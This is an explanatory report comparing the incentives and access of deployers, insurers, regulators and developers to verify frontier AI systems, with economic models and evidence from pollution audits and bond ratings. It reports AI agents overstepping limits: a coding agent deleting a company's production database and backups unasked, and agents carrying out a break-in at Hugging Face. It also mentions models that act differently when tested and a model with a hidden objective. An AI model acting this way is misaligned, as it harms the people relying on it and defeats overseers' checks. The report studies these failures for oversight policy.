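# Who has the incentive to verify frontier AI systems: deployers, insurers and regulators compared

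## What it takes to verify a frontier AI system, and who could do it

A frontier AI system is a general-purpose AI model that performs at or near the current best, together with the software and tools it uses to act. Companies let such systems write code, answer customers and run commands on live computers, and some of the resulting errors cost money or hurt people. Verifying a system means testing, inspecting or monitoring it to check whether it behaves as its maker claims and whether its risks are acceptable.

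Four parties could verify a frontier AI system. The developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, trains the model and controls its weights, the billions of learned numbers that determine what the model does. A deployer is an organisation, such as a hospital, bank or software firm, that uses the model in its own work or product. An insurer pays for certain losses in return for a premium. A government evaluator is a public body that tests AI models, such as the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) or the EU AI Office. Developers already test their own systems, but it is unclear which of the other three has the strongest reason and the best means to find the problems developers miss and get them fixed.

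### One error, from test to claim

In April 2026 Cursor, an AI coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs reservations, payments and vehicle tracking for car-rental firms. The founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that a single call to Railway, the cloud provider that stored the data, removed the database and all its volume-level backups. The resulting outage lasted 30 hours, according to the machine-written summary in *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents.

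An error of this kind can begin as a tendency in the model. In a small fraction of tasks, the agent meets an obstacle and issues a destructive command that nobody asked for. The developer can look for this tendency before release by running the agent through mock tasks, but this misses rare faults. Suppose the agent deletes protected data once in 10,000 sessions. A test of 1,000 sessions would have about a 90% chance of missing the fault, and the developer would need about 30,000 sessions for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Customers running a million sessions a day would encounter it about 100 times daily. Mock tasks also differ from real ones. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that, in limited internal use, failed in new ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed.

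The error next enters a deployer's workflow. In the PocketOS case, Cursor's maker deployed the model by building it into a product, and PocketOS deployed it by using that product. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that Crane, who has his own interest in where the blame falls, blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. Railway's interface let one call wipe a volume without confirmation, the backups were on the same volume as the live data, and access tokens with broad permissions let the agent reach from one environment into another. A deployer can find weaknesses like these by inspecting its own set-up, without special knowledge of the model.

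The rental firms, the injured third parties, had no practical way to test the agent. Crane wrote that some of them cannot operate without PocketOS.

The rest of this example is hypothetical. If PocketOS held a policy for this kind of loss, it would file a claim. The insurer would look for an exclusion (a clause that leaves a kind of loss out of the policy). If it found none, it would pay up to the policy limit, the most it owes under the contract. The insurer would learn of the fault after the harm, but it would also learn how much the fault cost. At renewal it could charge more or require a confirmation step before any deletion.

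A regulator might never hear of the case. California's law on frontier developers, SB 53, requires them to report "critical safety incidents". Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the law defines these narrowly, around death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. A lost rental database would probably not qualify. Even the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, did not trigger mandatory reporting, although OpenAI's agents carried it out.

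Detecting the error was easy for PocketOS because its database was missing. Correction, which means getting a discovered error repaired, restricted or withdrawn, fell to someone else. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reported that Railway had restored the data and broadened its rule that delays deletions by 48 hours. It had found no statements about corrective action from Cursor or Anthropic. Railway's change protects Railway's customers, but if the model tends to delete things, anyone who runs the same agent on another cloud is still at risk until Cursor's maker restricts the agent or Anthropic retrains the model.

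### Four questions for each party

How much a party can contribute depends on four things.

- What does it stand to lose? Its stake is the loss that it suffers itself if an error goes undetected. PocketOS faced the loss of its business; for a government evaluator the loss is one of reputation and public duty, which is harder to price.
- What can it see? Access runs from answers to queries up to model weights, training records and internal logs.
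- What skill and money does it have? Thirty thousand test sessions cost computing time, and somebody has to design them and recognise a fault in the results.
- Can it force a repair? A deployer can cancel a subscription and an insurer can refuse cover. Some regulators can order changes. A party with none of these levers can only publish what it found and hope.

A party that scores well on one question doesn't necessarily score well on another. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, observe that users, insurers, investors and policymakers bear the risks of frontier systems but have little ability to scrutinise them. Several of these authors work for evaluation organisations or for the AI Underwriting Company, an insurance business, and would gain from more demand for audits, but the same gap is visible in the PocketOS case.

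### Levels of access

The standard terms for access come from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). With black-box access, a verifier can send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, or its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer). White-box access gives the verifier the whole model, including the weights, and lets them fine-tune it (train it further). Outside-the-box access covers information about the model: source code, training data, documentation, deployment details and the results of the developer's own tests.

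Outside-the-box access is not a higher rung on the same ladder. A verifier with every document and no model cannot run a single test, and a verifier with the weights and no documents will struggle to trace a fault to the training data or the decision behind it. Applied to the deleting agent, the scheme looks like this:

| Access | What the verifier can do | What it could establish about the agent |
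|---|---|---|
| Queries only (black-box) | Run test tasks; try to provoke failures by hand or by automated search | That the agent deletes protected data in a given situation, and roughly how often |
| Partial internals (grey-box) | Use word probabilities or some activations to guide the search | How close the agent came to deleting in sessions where it did not |
| Weights (white-box) | Run stronger attacks, study internal mechanisms, fine-tune | Whether the tendency lies dormant, and what inside the model produces it |
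| Documents and logs (outside-the-box) | Inspect training data, methods, internal tests and records of use | Where the tendency came from, whether the developer knew, how often it has struck in practice |

Queries alone can give a verifier useful evidence. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats them as the necessary minimum because they yield concrete evidence about the actual system and anyone can repeat them. It also holds that the results are sure to match behaviour in practice, but this is no longer true, because some models now recognise when they are being tested and could behave differently. Casper and colleagues raise older concerns: the space of possible inputs is too large to cover, a verifier cannot tell the model apart from the filters around it, and a developer who knows the test can patch the answers without fixing the flaw.

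The value of deeper access depends on what the auditor is checking. Goyal, Cen and Ho simulated audits in which they varied how many layers of a model the auditor could see, how many queries it could make and how large a neural network it could train to do the auditing. Queries and computing power mattered more than access for estimating the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. Access was decisive for catching a developer who passes off the model's response to some other input as the real one. In a test of detecting lies by four large language models, the first hidden layer that the auditor could see was crucial and deeper ones added little. The first two tasks used small classifiers the researchers had trained, so the exact trade-offs may not carry over to frontier systems. Goyal and colleagues also cite an auditing game with a language model, in which a team with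 the weights and training data uncovered a hidden objective and a team with only query access did not.

If that pattern holds, an outsider who pays for enough queries could measure the failure rate of an agent that isn't hiding anything. Paying for more queries is a poorer substitute for access when the model or its developer may be concealing something.

Verifiers also need internal documents. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) notes that an auditor with restricted access to procedures and evaluation methods can confirm what a policy intends but not that it works. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had some of this material when it reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists a version of the report with five passages omitted from the public text, a draft of an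 internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

At the start of 2026, outside evaluators mostly had only query access to models, and little time to use it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators typically got days rather than weeks. Apollo Research, a private evaluator, and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The outside inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in was also limited. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven pre-agreed questions and could not query the main model involved.

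AI companies gave outside evaluators more access that autumn. In October, Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that Anthropic had given six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same system access as its own risk assessors, but had withheld customer data, legally privileged material and the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI signed up Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that their access may include model checkpoints (saved versions from training), source code, training data, monitoring systems and staff, depending on the task.

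The assessors' access is more limited than the list suggests. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to staff it has not pre-approved, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that spent four months inside OpenAI and had the right to explain publicly the limits of its work.

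The developers chose all these evaluators, and none of the ones they have named is an insurer or a government body. A private evaluator usually doesn't stand to lose much itself. It checks on behalf of someone else, which raises the question of whose interests it serves.

### Why a party may check too little, and who pays

An externality is a cost that falls on someone outside the decision that caused it. A developer deciding how long to test a coding agent has little reason to consider a rental firm's lost bookings unless a law or contract makes the developer pay for them. The internalised share is the fraction of the total harm that falls on the party deciding how thoroughly to check the system. If a deletion costs PocketOS $50,000 and its customers $150,000, and the customers recover nothing, PocketOS's internalised share is one quarter.

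A principal-agent problem arises when one party acts on behalf of another but has its own interests, and the other party cannot fully observe what it does. Anthropic pays Accenture directly to evaluate it, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The public wants candid findings from that work, but Accenture also has an interest in keeping Anthropic as a commercial partner.

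Moral hazard means taking less care because someone else will bear the loss. A software firm whose insurance policy covers all data loss has less reason to spend a week restricting its coding agent's permissions.

Liability law decides how much of the cost of a harm falls on the party that caused it. Under negligence, the injured party must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Following common practice is not always a defence. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 American case in which the court ruled against a tugboat for lacking a working radio receiver. Although tugs commonly had none, the court ruled this way because a receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo. A court could reason the same way about a coding agent that can wipe a database without asking first.

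Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm it caused, however careful it was. A rental firm suing over a deleted database would still have to prove that the agent caused its loss, but not that the developer's testing fell short. This matters because the developer holds most of the evidence about testing, and Kierans and colleagues argue that this opacity makes it hard to establish liability at all. Strict liability and negligence are both less effective when the defendant is judgment-proof, meaning that the harm exceeds what it can pay.

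### The developer as the baseline

Any case for an outside verifier has to start from what the developer would do anyway, and the developer has large advantages. It has the weights, the training records and the logs, and it has observed the model throughout its development. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives as one aim of its programme closing the gap between what evaluators understand about a company's systems and what the company itself understands, so Anthropic acknowledges that the gap exists. The developer can also fix the problems it finds. When OpenAI's long-running model misbehaved in internal use, OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and worked on the model's alignment, all without needing anyone's permission. When a model's weights are closed, a deployer can restrict what the agent does and a regulator may be able to order it off the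 market, but only the developer can retrain the underlying model.

The developer's incentives are less reassuring. The developer earns money from release and loses ground to rivals when it delays, while much of the harm from a missed error falls on deployers and their customers. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents of "loss of control" and an internal culture that puts growth ahead of safety. Those are a plaintiff's claims, and developers also have reasons to test, since unreliable products lose customers and serious accidents invite lawsuits. An outside party is therefore useful when it catches errors that the developer missed or had little reason to look for, or when it gets the developer to fix something sooner than it otherwise would have.

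## Economic models of how much each party will check

Economists treat checking as something a company buys until another dollar of it would prevent less than a dollar of harm to the company.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply this reasoning to companies that deploy AI agents. In their model, each deployer chooses how much effort to put into verification, and each extra unit of effort costs more than the last. The deployer weighs that cost against the share of the harm from unchecked output that it bears itself. If that share is below 1, the deployer checks less than would be best for society, and its checking falls towards zero as the share does. Catalini, Hui and Wu give the formal version in a footnote and leave the full treatment to a later draft, but the assumptions are standard and the result is easy to reproduce with numbers.

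### A worked example

Suppose a coding agent has a flaw that will cause $10m of harm unless somebody catches it. Let v be the chance of catching it, and let the cost of achieving that chance be ½kv², with k = $20m. A 10% chance then costs $100,000, a 20% chance $400,000 and a 50% chance $2.5m. The cost rises faster than the chance because testers run the cheap and obvious tests first.

Raising v a little costs k × v per unit of increase, and it saves the party in charge its share, s, of the $10m. The party stops where the two are equal:

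v = s × $10m ÷ k

A party that bore all the harm would choose v = 0.5, which is also the best level for society. A deployer that bears 20% of the harm chooses 0.1, and an insurer that would pay for 40% chooses 0.2.

The value of k depends on who is checking, because better access and more skill make a flaw cheaper to find. The last two rows of the table vary k as well as the share. All the numbers are illustrative.

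| Who decides | Share of harm | k | Chance of catching the flaw | Cost of checking | Expected harm averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society | 100% | $20m | 0.5 | $2.5m | $5m |
| Deployer | 20% | $20m | 0.1 | $0.1m | $1m |
| Insurer | 40% | $20m | 0.2 | $0.4m | $2m |
| Insurer with poor access | 40% | $40m | 0.1 | $0.2m | $1m |
| Developer with full access | 10% | $5m | 0.2 | $0.1m | $2m |

A large stake doesn't help much if checking is expensive. The insurer with poor access catches no more than the deployer, although it stands to lose twice as much. The developer bears the least harm, but it can search at a quarter of the deployer's cost and so catches as much as the insurer with better access.

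The benefit of raising a party's share of the harm also shrinks as the share grows. With k at $20m, raising the share from 20% to 40% leaves society $0.7m better off after the cost of checking, while raising it from 80% to 100% adds only $0.1m. A law that made a party bear half the harm would achieve three quarters of the possible gain.

The insurer's row needs a caveat because insurers often rely on their clients to do the testing, which creates moral hazard. Full cover could reduce v from 0.1 to zero unless the insurer does its own checks or makes cover depend on the client's checks.

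Catalini and colleagues also predict that a deployer will spend more on verification as it runs more agents, and less as the agents become better behaved. The second prediction is reasonable if the deployer knows how well its agents behave, but it probably doesn't know this when a fault occurs once in 10,000 sessions.

### When many deployers share one model

Thousands of companies may use the same model. If one of them reports a flaw and the developer repairs it, all of them benefit, so each would rather someone else did the testing. Catalini and colleagues call verification a public good because one deployer's effort produces legal precedents, tools and safety knowledge that the others get for free.

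As another illustration, suppose the same $10m of harm is spread evenly over ten deployers, so that each would lose $1m. Any of them can find the flaw at the costs given above, and a single report is enough to get it repaired for everyone. When deciding how hard to look, each deployer considers only its own $1m loss and allows for the chance that one of the other nine will find the flaw anyway. Each chooses a v of about 0.036, and together they catch the flaw 31% of the time. If the ten acted as one company, each would choose about 0.135 and they would catch it 77% of the time. A hundred deployers who each stand to lose $100,000 would catch it 30% of the time if they decided separately and 94% if they acted as one company. Having more deployers therefore adds potential testers but doesn't raise the detection rate when each decides alone.

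In this result, each deployer checks far too little because it ignores what its report would save the others. Weak liability plays no part, since each deployer bears the whole of its own loss. The formula in the footnote does not show this distinction, because it uses a single fraction for both weak liability and benefits that go to other firms. Strict liability, one of the remedies the three economists propose, would fix only weak liability.

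An insurer could reduce the free-riding by pooling the losses. If it covered 40 of the hundred deployers, it would stand to lose 40% of the total, a larger share than any of its clients. A government evaluator could in principle take the whole $10m loss into account, though it would pay none of it.

Free-riding mainly affects the search for flaws in the shared model. A firm can't rely on other customers to discover that it keeps its only backup next to its live data. Deployers therefore have better reason to inspect their own permissions and backups than to look for flaws in the model.

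### Firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause

The models so far assume that each party can pay its share. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out what happens when a party can't. Someone with $30,000 who could cause $100,000 of harm will act as if the harm were only $30,000, because that is all they can lose.

In Shavell's model, a party chooses a level of care, x, which lowers the probability p(x) of an accident that does harm H. The best level for society minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm, x + p(x)H. A party whose assets, y, are smaller than H can lose at most y, so if it is risk-neutral, it minimises roughly x + p(x)y and takes less care. Shavell proves that under strict liability a party with very few assets takes no care, and that above some level of assets, care rises with assets.

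The same reasoning applies to a frontier developer. In an example with invented numbers, a $100m precaution would cut the yearly chance of a $50bn harm from 1% to 0.5%. The expected saving to society is 0.5% of $50bn, or $250m a year, which is 2.5 times the cost. A developer with $5bn of assets can lose only $5bn, so its own expected saving is $25m a year. It would reject the precaution, as would any firm with less than $20bn to lose.

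Under negligence that threshold is lower, because proper care removes the firm's liability instead of only making an accident less likely. If a court would treat the $100m precaution as proper care, the firm compares its cost with a full 1% of its assets, so the precaution pays for itself if the firm has at least $10bn in assets. Shavell shows that, in general, negligence produces efficient care at asset levels where strict liability does not. This works only if the court can tell whether the firm took the precaution.

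Insurance would put more money at stake, but firms whose assets are smaller than the harm they could cause have little reason to buy it, because most of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. In Shavell's model, such a firm never buys cover if it is risk-neutral, which is one argument for making insurance compulsory.

Suppose the law forced the $5bn developer to carry $20bn of cover. If the insurer could observe the precaution, its expected payout would fall by $100m and, in a competitive market, so would the premium. The developer would also save $25m in its own expected losses, so the precaution would now be worth taking. If the insurer couldn't observe it, the premium wouldn't fall and the developer would save only the $25m. If the harm were less than $20bn, it would save nothing. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability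 insurance*, reaches the same general conclusion that compulsory cover tends to improve incentives when insurers can observe care and to dilute them when they can't.

### Whether the largest developers are judgment-proof

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) doubts that judgment-proofness is the main problem at the largest AI companies. He had earlier argued that it was the main distortion in the industry, and he writes that the new conclusion surprised him. Trout works for an insurer, the AI Underwriting Company, but says it did not fund the research.

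His test is whether a developer could pay a $20bn judgment, a sum he chose because he estimates that no company could assemble more commercial insurance. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each have net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars, and he thinks it extremely unlikely that any of them would fail to pay. Many start-ups plausibly would fail to pay. He was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic, whose investors might put in more money after a disaster or might pull out. His figures date from mid-2025, and both companies have grown a great deal since.

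The test shows that insurance would add little to what Alphabet already stands to lose. But Alphabet might still be unable to pay for a catastrophe, which could cost far more than the $20bn that insurers can offer at most. For harms that large, the judgment-proof problem applies even to the richest developers.

Trout finds other reasons why developers would take too little care, and he thinks that they matter at least as much.

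The first is the race for market share. Competition gives developers a reason to fix errors that customers notice, such as invented facts, because fixing them would win business. Preventing a rare catastrophe brings no comparable advantage. A start-up that loses billions a year is also more likely to fail because it falls behind than because of a rare lawsuit. As evidence of neglect, Trout cites press reports of rushed tests for dangerous capabilities and a survey in which 70% of machine-learning researchers said safety research deserved higher priority. The survey is only weak support because it measures opinions, not returns on spending.

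Developers can free-ride on each other's safety research, much as the ten deployers free-ride, because one developer pays for the research up front and rivals can then copy the results. They can also free-ride on the industry's shared reputation. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the whole US nuclear industry suffered for one operator's failure. A careless AI developer could likewise do most of its damage to competitors' businesses, and none of those competitors can force it to be careful.

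Overconfidence would distort a developer's decisions even if the developer bore all the harm. Trout argues that start-up founders tend to be optimists, and that the company willing to release a powerful system first may well be the one that most underestimates its risks. Companies are slow to correct this misjudgment when errors are rare, because they have few to learn from.

A developer that could pay the full $50bn would also reject the $100m precaution if it believed the risk to be a tenth of its true size. It would think the precaution cut the yearly chance from 0.1% to 0.05%, and would value it at $25m, the same figure as for the firm with $5bn but for a different reason. Higher liability would do little to change this developer's decision, whereas an outsider with a more accurate estimate of the risk could help a lot.

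Trout also considers developers' hope of a government rescue, which would limit their losses much as bankruptcy does. He finds much less distortion for frequent, small errors that hurt customers, where the market already pushes developers to improve. If he is right, outside verifiers can add the most on rare harms to people who never chose to use the product.

### How often a regulator will inspect

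A regulator doesn't lose money when an AI system fails, so its incentives need a separate model. Game theorists use the inspection game, in which a developer chooses whether to follow a safety rule and a regulator chooses whether to inspect, each without knowing what the other will do.

Suppose that breaking the rule saves the developer $10m and the fine is $50m. An inspection costs the regulator $2m, and catching a violation is worth $20m to it in averted harm, public credit and anything else it values. If the regulator always inspected, the developer would always comply, so inspections would find nothing and the regulator would stop paying for them. If it never inspected, the developer would always break the rule, and inspecting would become worthwhile. The only stable outcome is for the developer to break the rule some of the time and the regulator to inspect some of the time, both unpredictably.

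The developer is indifferent between complying and cheating when the expected fine equals the gain from cheating, so the inspection rate must be the gain divided by the fine, $10m ÷ $50m, or 20%. The regulator is indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting when the expected value of an inspection equals its cost, so the violation rate must be the inspection cost divided by the value of catching a violation, $2m ÷ $20m, or 10%.

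The fine doesn't appear in the second calculation, so the violation rate stays at 10% even if lawmakers double the fine to $100m. With the larger fine, the regulator needs to inspect only 10% of the time to keep the developer in check, so it cuts inspections to that level and saves some money, but no one is safer.

| Illustration | Inspection rate | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20% | 10% |
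| Fine doubles to $100m | 10% | 10% |
| Inspection cost halves to $1m | 20% | 5% |
| Inspectors miss half of all violations | 40% | 20% |

The last row shows the effect of limited access. A regulator that can only send queries to a model may inspect a developer that is breaking the rules and find nothing. If it misses half of all violations, each inspection is worth half as much to it, so violations must be twice as common before inspecting is worthwhile.

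This odd result about fines depends on several assumptions, most importantly that the regulator can't commit in advance to how often it will inspect. If a statute required it to inspect slightly more than 20% of the time, whatever it expected to find, a developer facing the $50m fine would always comply. A larger fine would then let the regulator get full compliance with fewer inspections.

The value of catching a violation must also not depend on the fine. If a regulator kept the money or won more praise for bigger penalties, a higher fine would increase its gain from each catch, and violations would fall. The fine must be larger than the gain from cheating, or the developer would cheat even if it expected an inspection every time. The developer must also be able to pay, because raising a fine from $10bn to $20bn has no effect on a company with $5bn.

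### Why a regulator might not enforce

*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) drops the inspection game's assumption that the regulator gains from catching a violation. It uses evolutionary game theory, in which players copy whoever is doing better instead of calculating their best move. In its model, users either adopt an AI system or stay away, developers either build it safely or cut corners, and regulators either enforce the rules or don't. The regulator can be a private audit firm to which a government has delegated the job.

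In the basic version, a regulator gets its funding whenever people adopt AI, whether or not it enforces anything. Enforcement costs money, and punishing an offender costs more, so the regulator always does better by doing nothing. No regulator imposes the penalty for developers, however severe it is on paper, so developers cut corners. Users adopt AI if they benefit even from an unsafe system, and otherwise avoid it.

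Alalawi and colleagues then add a bonus for each unsafe developer that a regulator catches. In some of their simulations this produces a cycle. Regulators profit from enforcement while there are unsafe developers to catch, and enforcement makes it profitable for developers to be safe. Once developers are safe, regulators have nobody left to catch, so they stop enforcing and the unsafe developers return.

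This is a dynamic version of the inspection game. If everyone adopts AI, the model is in equilibrium when the enforcement rate equals the cost of safety divided by the penalty, and the violation rate equals the cost of enforcement divided by the regulator's net bonus (the bonus for catching a violation minus the cost of punishing it). Some violations persist because a regulator that depends on these bonuses needs violations to catch. With the values used in the simulations, both rates are one third.

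Making users more selective works better in the model. If they adopt AI only where the regulator has a reputation for enforcing the rules, a lax regulator loses its funding as well as its bonuses. With funding of 4 units and an enforcement cost of 0.5, the model can settle into safe development, active enforcement and full adoption. When enforcement costs 5 units, more than the funding brings in, selective users are no longer enough. The expense of testing frontier models could therefore prevent this outcome, so Alalawi and colleagues recommend public investment in testing capacity.

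This suggests that deployers could check whether the regulator tests the model, which is less work than testing it themselves. Their checking would influence the regulator only if the regulator's income depended on adoption. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), in which language models play the same three-way game, mentions that this could happen through a tax on AI sales or a government that invests more in regulation as use grows. Deployers' checks would not influence a public evaluator with a fixed budget in this way.

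*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) is a successor that models users more closely. Users and developers interact repeatedly, and trust is defined as checking less often. The penalty for unsafe development is built into the rules, so no regulator decides whether to impose it. The model has three long-run outcomes: unsafe systems that nobody uses, unsafe systems that everybody uses, and safe systems that everybody uses. The safe outcome requires a penalty larger than the extra cost of safety, and a cost of checking low enough that users still check occasionally.

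The payoffs explain why vigilant users alone are not enough to keep developers safe. A developer that cheats a vigilant user earns money for one round and then loses the customer, so vigilance makes safety profitable. But once most developers are safe, users who don't check do slightly better than users who do, and others copy them. As vigilance disappears, only the penalty deters developers from cutting corners, and they start again if it is smaller than the cost of safety. Deployers who stop checking a coding agent after a few good months would be repeating this pattern.

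These evolutionary models use invented payoffs and assume a population of regulators who copy the most successful among them, although a country may have only one body that tests frontier AI systems. The models therefore can't predict how often any real agency will enforce. They are still useful for identifying what to ask about an agency, namely whether its budget, reputation or staff careers suffer when it fails to check.

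### Errors without a test, and verifiers without access

All of these models assume that somebody knows what to look for. In the worked example, a party can always pay for a better chance of catching the flaw, but if nobody has a test for it, k is in effect infinite and every party chooses v = 0, however much it stands to lose. Liability and insurance can't induce checking until a test exists, although they may encourage somebody to invent one. Trout concedes that insurers struggle with risks that nobody has identified, and adds that it is unclear which institution does better.

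Other errors can be tested for, but the result takes years to arrive. Catalini and colleagues model the cost of verification as proportional to the time before an outcome is known. In their model, advice on corporate strategy is far more expensive to verify than code that crashes at once, even if an expert can read the advice in an afternoon, because the expert is answerable for the result until it arrives. They expect deployers to check samples of such work where failure would cause the deployer large losses, and to leave the rest unchecked.

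Having one AI system check another lowers the cost, but the two may share blind spots. Two independent checkers that each miss 10% of flaws will together miss 1%, but if the second is a copy of the first, they could miss the full 10%. Catalini and colleagues warn that errors could then accumulate while the amount of work counted as verified holds steady.

The models also treat access as a fixed number, but in practice the developer decides much of what outsiders may see. If the developer withholds its logs and this doubles an insurer's k, the insurer's chance of catching the flaw in the worked example falls from 0.2 to 0.1. The developer also decides whether to act on a report, while the example assumes that every catch leads to a repair. If only half of them did, the expected value of finding a flaw would halve, and every outsider would check half as much.

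## Experiments and records on auditors and inspectors in other industries

Factories, bond issuers and car owners have had outside checkers for decades. Like AI evaluators, these checkers face a choice between reporting what they find and pleasing whoever hired them. Economists have measured how that choice changes with who hires them, who pays them and whether anybody repeats their work. Two of the studies are randomised experiments from the Indian state of Gujarat. The others use records of existing markets, which cover far more cases but leave more room for other explanations.

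### Auditors in Gujarat

Gujarat has required private pollution audits since 1996, when its High Court introduced them because government inspections did not seem to be enforcing the standards. A plant with high pollution potential hires and pays an audit firm. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures the plant's smoke and waste water, and reports to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The regulator can disqualify an auditor for false reports, and a plant that files no audit can lose its water and electricity.

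Hardly anyone believed the audit reports. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors evidently did not take the readings they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change the auditors' terms. Their sample was all 473 small and medium-sized plants that had to file these audits in two industrial regions. They randomly chose about half and put them on a reformed system for two years, with four changes:

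- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges, which never audited these plants themselves, repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits. These visits are called back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

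Near the end, the colleges also made surprise visits to a sample of plants on the ordinary system, so the researchers could compare reported and actual pollution under both systems.

| | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |
| Dust readings that auditors put just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings that back-checks put just under the limit | 19% | 14% |

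Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that only 7% of dust readings broke the legal limit, while the back-checks put the figure at 59%. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80% but didn't end them, since auditors still reported far more readings between 75% and 100% of the limit than the colleges found.

Audit firms that worked under both systems at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the reformed one, so better auditors joining the reformed system can't explain the improvement.

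Pollution also fell at the plants with reformed audits. About six months after the last audit, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary), though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to twice as large. The fall came from the dirtiest plants and was mostly in water pollution. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

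Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, but warn that both figures rest on strong assumptions.

The experiment can't show how much each of the four changes contributed, because 473 plants were too few to test them separately. But when the accuracy bonus began, the pollution levels that auditors reported jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the reformed plants and not at the others. That suggests the bonus mattered, although every reformed plant got it at the same time, so something else that changed at those plants then could also explain the jump. Back-checks also seem to have had their own effect. Auditors who had recently had an unexpected back-check at an ordinary plant then reported more accurately at other ordinary plants. Random assignment and central payment started together at the same plants, so the data can't separate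 their effects.

### Inspectors who choose where to go

The same economists ran a second experiment in Gujarat, on the government's own inspectors. The regulator oversees about 20,000 plants and can't visit them all often. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group out of 960 plants. The regulator had to assign the extra visits at random instead of letting inspectors use their judgment as they normally would.

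Compliance rose only slightly. The random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits inspectors had chosen to make, and extreme violators are the ones the regulator punishes hard. In an earlier version of the paper, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2014) estimated that an average inspection cost a plant about half as much in the treatment group as in the control group.

The 2018 paper uses the results to model how the regulator chooses which plants to inspect. Half of the plants get less than one inspection a year, while those the regulator expects to be the dirtiest may get ten. In simulations, targeted inspections cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. The inspection game in the previous section left out the possibility that a regulator has some idea of who is cheating and can target its inspections accordingly.

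But Duflo and colleagues also find that the regulator's information about pollution is poor, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. The regulator's guesses were much better than chance but still missed a lot. The audit reform had a clearer effect on pollution than doubling inspections did, perhaps because it gave the regulator more accurate readings to act on.

An AI regulator has only a handful of frontier developers to watch, so deciding whom to visit is easier than deciding which of thousands of possible failures to test for. If the Gujarat findings apply to AI, the regulator should follow leads, such as complaints from deployers and odd entries in a developer's logs, and expect little from running more tests picked at random.

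### Who pays

Bond ratings, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay, offer an unusually clean record of a change in who pays the rater. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) describes how Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, while Standard & Poor's (S&P) kept charging investors until it made the same switch in 1974. For four years, issuers paid Moody's and investors paid S&P to rate the same bonds.

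Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) compared S&P's bond ratings with Moody's ratings of the same bonds. While investors paid S&P, its ratings were lower than Moody's. After S&P began charging issuers instead, its ratings rose to the same level as Moody's. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that promised higher fees or had lower credit quality, where the temptation to do so was greatest. An agency that had become more optimistic about the economy would probably have raised the others too. The comparison can't show which set of ratings was more accurate, because a lower rating isn't necessarily a truer one.

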